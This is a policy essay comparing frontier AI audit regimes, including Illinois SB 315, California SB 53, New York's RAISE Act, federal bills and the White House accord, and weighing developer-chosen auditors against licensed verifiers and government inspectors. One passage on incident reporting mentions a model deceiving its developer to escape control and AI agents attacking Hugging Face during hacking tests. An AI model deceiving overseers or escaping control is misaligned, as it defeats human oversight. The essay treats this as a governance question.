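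California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, rely mainly on disclosure. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* says that both require large developers to adopt a safety framework, publish reports on their models and tell state regulators about critical safety incidents. Under SB 53, a developer must say to what extent it involved outside evaluators, but it does not have to involve any.

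Accounts differ on whether New York's law requires audits. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that it required a single audit when a developer first became large enough to qualify. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's analysis, groups the amended New York law with those that rely on developers to assess and disclose their own risks, and treats independent verification as new in Illinois. Cooley's account is probably more reliable because it addresses the amended text.

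| | EU Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an outside assessment? | Companies that sign the code | Nobody | Probably nobody | Large developers, every year |
| Who chooses and pays? | The developer | The developer, if it uses one | The developer, if it uses one | The developer |
| What can the assessor see? | Whatever is "appropriate" | No set minimum | No set minimum | All "reasonably necessary" material |
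| What must developers publish? | Summaries where necessary, with fuller reports to the regulator | A safety framework and reports on models | A safety framework and reports on models | The same, plus a redacted audit report |
| What can follow a bad finding? | The Commission can demand changes or impose fines | The state can seek penalties if the developer broke the law | The state can seek penalties if the developer broke the law | The state can seek up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
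| When does it apply? | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Mostly from 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

Two California bills from 2025 dealt with auditors. SB 813 proposed that the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI systems, and that developers with a certificate receive some protection if they were sued over harm. That protection would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but it would also make lenient certifiers more attractive to them. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints about them.

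### What an auditor in Illinois will check

CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that SB 315 passed the state's House 110 to 0 and its Senate 52 to 5, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earned more than $500 million in the previous year.

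Each developer will choose and pay its own auditor. It may not make the fee depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not define "financial interest". The phrase would rule out an auditor that owned shares in the developer, but it is less clear whether it would rule out one like Accenture, which sells AI services through a joint business with Anthropic. The audit provisions also don't prevent a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year. Even Gujarat's limit on how long an auditor could stay with a plant did not stop false reporting.

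The developer also writes many of the criteria. It must publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous and how it protects models from theft. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, which includes keeping to this framework. The audit would not necessarily identify a weak framework, so a developer could pass by promising little and doing it. The developer can also weaken its framework, provided it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

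TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Brundage and colleagues partly agree, acknowledging that nobody has agreed on sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. Illinois avoids much of this difficulty by measuring developers against their own frameworks. An auditor can check whether a company ran a promised test without deciding whether it was the right test, but this makes the audit less informative about safety.

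The Act gives auditors fairly strong access. The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published under the Act. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, or require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The auditor must also assess internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have enough authority. Judging this properly would probably require interviews, which the Act does not expressly guarantee.

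The whistleblower provisions could make those interviews difficult. They protect safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to the state, to a federal authority or to certain people inside the company. That list does not include the auditor, so an employee who raised a concern only with the auditor might have to rely on other laws for protection. The dispute over why OpenAI fired three employees shows how uncertain an employee's position can then be. Adding auditors to the list would be a simple improvement.

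The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It can redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security or public safety, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says that state officials will receive full reports, but under the bill they receive a redacted copy, and any further access is also "with redactions". However, another clause exempts unredacted reports held by officials from public-records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some. If officials cannot get unredacted reports, the state will have to decide whether to sue a developer without seeing everything its auditor found.

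Only the attorney general can sue. The Act does not require a developer to follow the auditor's recommendations, but a developer that fails to comply with its own framework violates the Act, so a critical report could become evidence in court. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The same limits apply to a developer that fails to hire an auditor. Since a moderate audit might cost roughly $1 million, the penalty alone would not deter a company worth billions, though the damage to its reputation might.

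Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. Most of the Act's definition concerns deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the attack on Hugging Face would qualify. The agents caused no known injuries, and OpenAI was testing their hacking skills rather than their honesty, so classification would depend mostly on how much the attack raised the risk of catastrophe.

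### Federal bills and the White House accord

Congress could replace this system of state laws with a national one. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), a bill called the Great American AI Act appeared on 4 June. It would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, more often than Illinois does. It would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years, which would stop states from experimenting with stricter rules. House Democrats rejected the bill within hours.

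A narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), followed on 23 July. It would set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for private verification of AI, says the bill would license competing organisations to check whether developers had adequately reduced catastrophic risks. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable.

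CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive endorsed the plan for mandatory outside reviews. Reuters reported that OpenAI also called in September for mandatory national safety rules. The company's support makes mandatory audits more likely but gives little indication of how strict they would be. A large developer may prefer one national audit to several state ones, and smaller competitors would find the cost harder to bear if Congress set the threshold low.

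Illinois can let developers comply with federal rules instead of its own, but only if those rules require independent audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter. A federal law that required only disclosure would not qualify, though Congress could still override the state's law.

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

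The accord covers some companies that had not promised to host embedded assessors, and a board committee would at least give auditors someone senior to report to. But a company could ignore or replace its auditor without breaking any law. The accord could still help if companies published their auditors' names, terms and findings, because the public could then see which companies were keeping their commitments.

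### Developer-chosen auditors, licensed verifiers or government inspectors

The main argument for letting developers choose their auditors is that audits could start soon. A developer can pick a firm with the right skills and agree with it on how to protect secrets. Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the House, told CBS News that small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could do the work. Financial auditing has long worked in roughly this way, and investors still find it useful.

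Didech may be somewhat optimistic about the supply of auditors. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on assessing frontier AI safety in specialised nonprofits and government institutes. That may still be enough to audit a few companies annually. If each audit took ten people six months, six audits would take 30 person-years. A more serious shortage would arise if the law also required outsiders to test every new model in depth, or if every audit needed the same few experts in biological weapons.

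Capture is the greater problem with this model. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts can become rubber stamps, as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Banning fees that depend on the result does not prevent this, because auditors still want to be hired the next year, as Gujarat's auditors did.

Supporters of licensed verifiers want to keep the speed of private firms but make their right to operate depend on a licence. The law would set a goal, such as adequately reducing catastrophic risk, and verifiers would compete to find better ways of testing for it. This suits a field where a testing method can become obsolete within months. A verifier that could lose its licence, and all its clients with it, has a reason to resist pressure from any one client.

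The government would struggle to know which verifiers' licences to revoke. Fathom wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes", but catastrophes are rare. Suppose the clients of a strict verifier each have a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe per year and the clients of a lax one each have a 1% chance. If each verifier oversees five developers for ten years, the strict one has a 78% chance of a clean record and the lax one a 61% chance. The most likely result is that both have clean records. Their records would differ only after a catastrophe had happened. The government would do better to judge verifiers by near misses and by repeating some of their tests.

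Critics with different perspectives also say the FRONTIER Act would respond too slowly. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to press companies to close gaps in their safeguards early, not only when a catastrophe is imminent. Without that power, a licensing system could identify a danger and leave it in place.

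A government inspector would depend least on the developer's goodwill, because the inspector could have a legal right to enter, demand records and order changes, and would not need the company's fee. Officials can also hold security clearances and compare confidential evidence from several companies without publishing it. For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues think governments will probably have to take part in AAL-4 audits. The UK's AI Security Institute, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, shows that a government can recruit people able to test advanced models. Its American counterpart has had far fewer resources.

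Inspectors can lose their independence too. The FAA had legal authority over Boeing but still came to depend on the company's engineers. A president can try to install a loyal official to lead an oversight office, and a government that uses a company's AI for defence may be reluctant to declare it unsafe. If inspectors work mostly in secret, the public may have trouble telling whether they are withholding information because it is sensitive or to protect a supplier.

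A combination is probably better than any of the three alone. A regulator could license several auditors, assign one to each developer and pay them from a levy on the industry. The regulator's own staff could then repeat part of each audit. Developers could object to an auditor with a conflict of interest but could not choose the replacement. This would draw on scarce private expertise and remove the auditor's main reason to please the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular payment model, because there is little evidence about how the alternatives perform.

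From 2027, Illinois will charge large developers for their share of the cost of running the Act, and legislators could extend that charge to pay for auditors. Even if developers continue to choose their own auditors, the state could have a second team repeat a random part of each audit from 2028, as engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The Act does not provide for this. If the second team regularly found serious problems that the first had missed, legislators would have evidence from the AI industry that audits are less reliable when developers choose their auditors.
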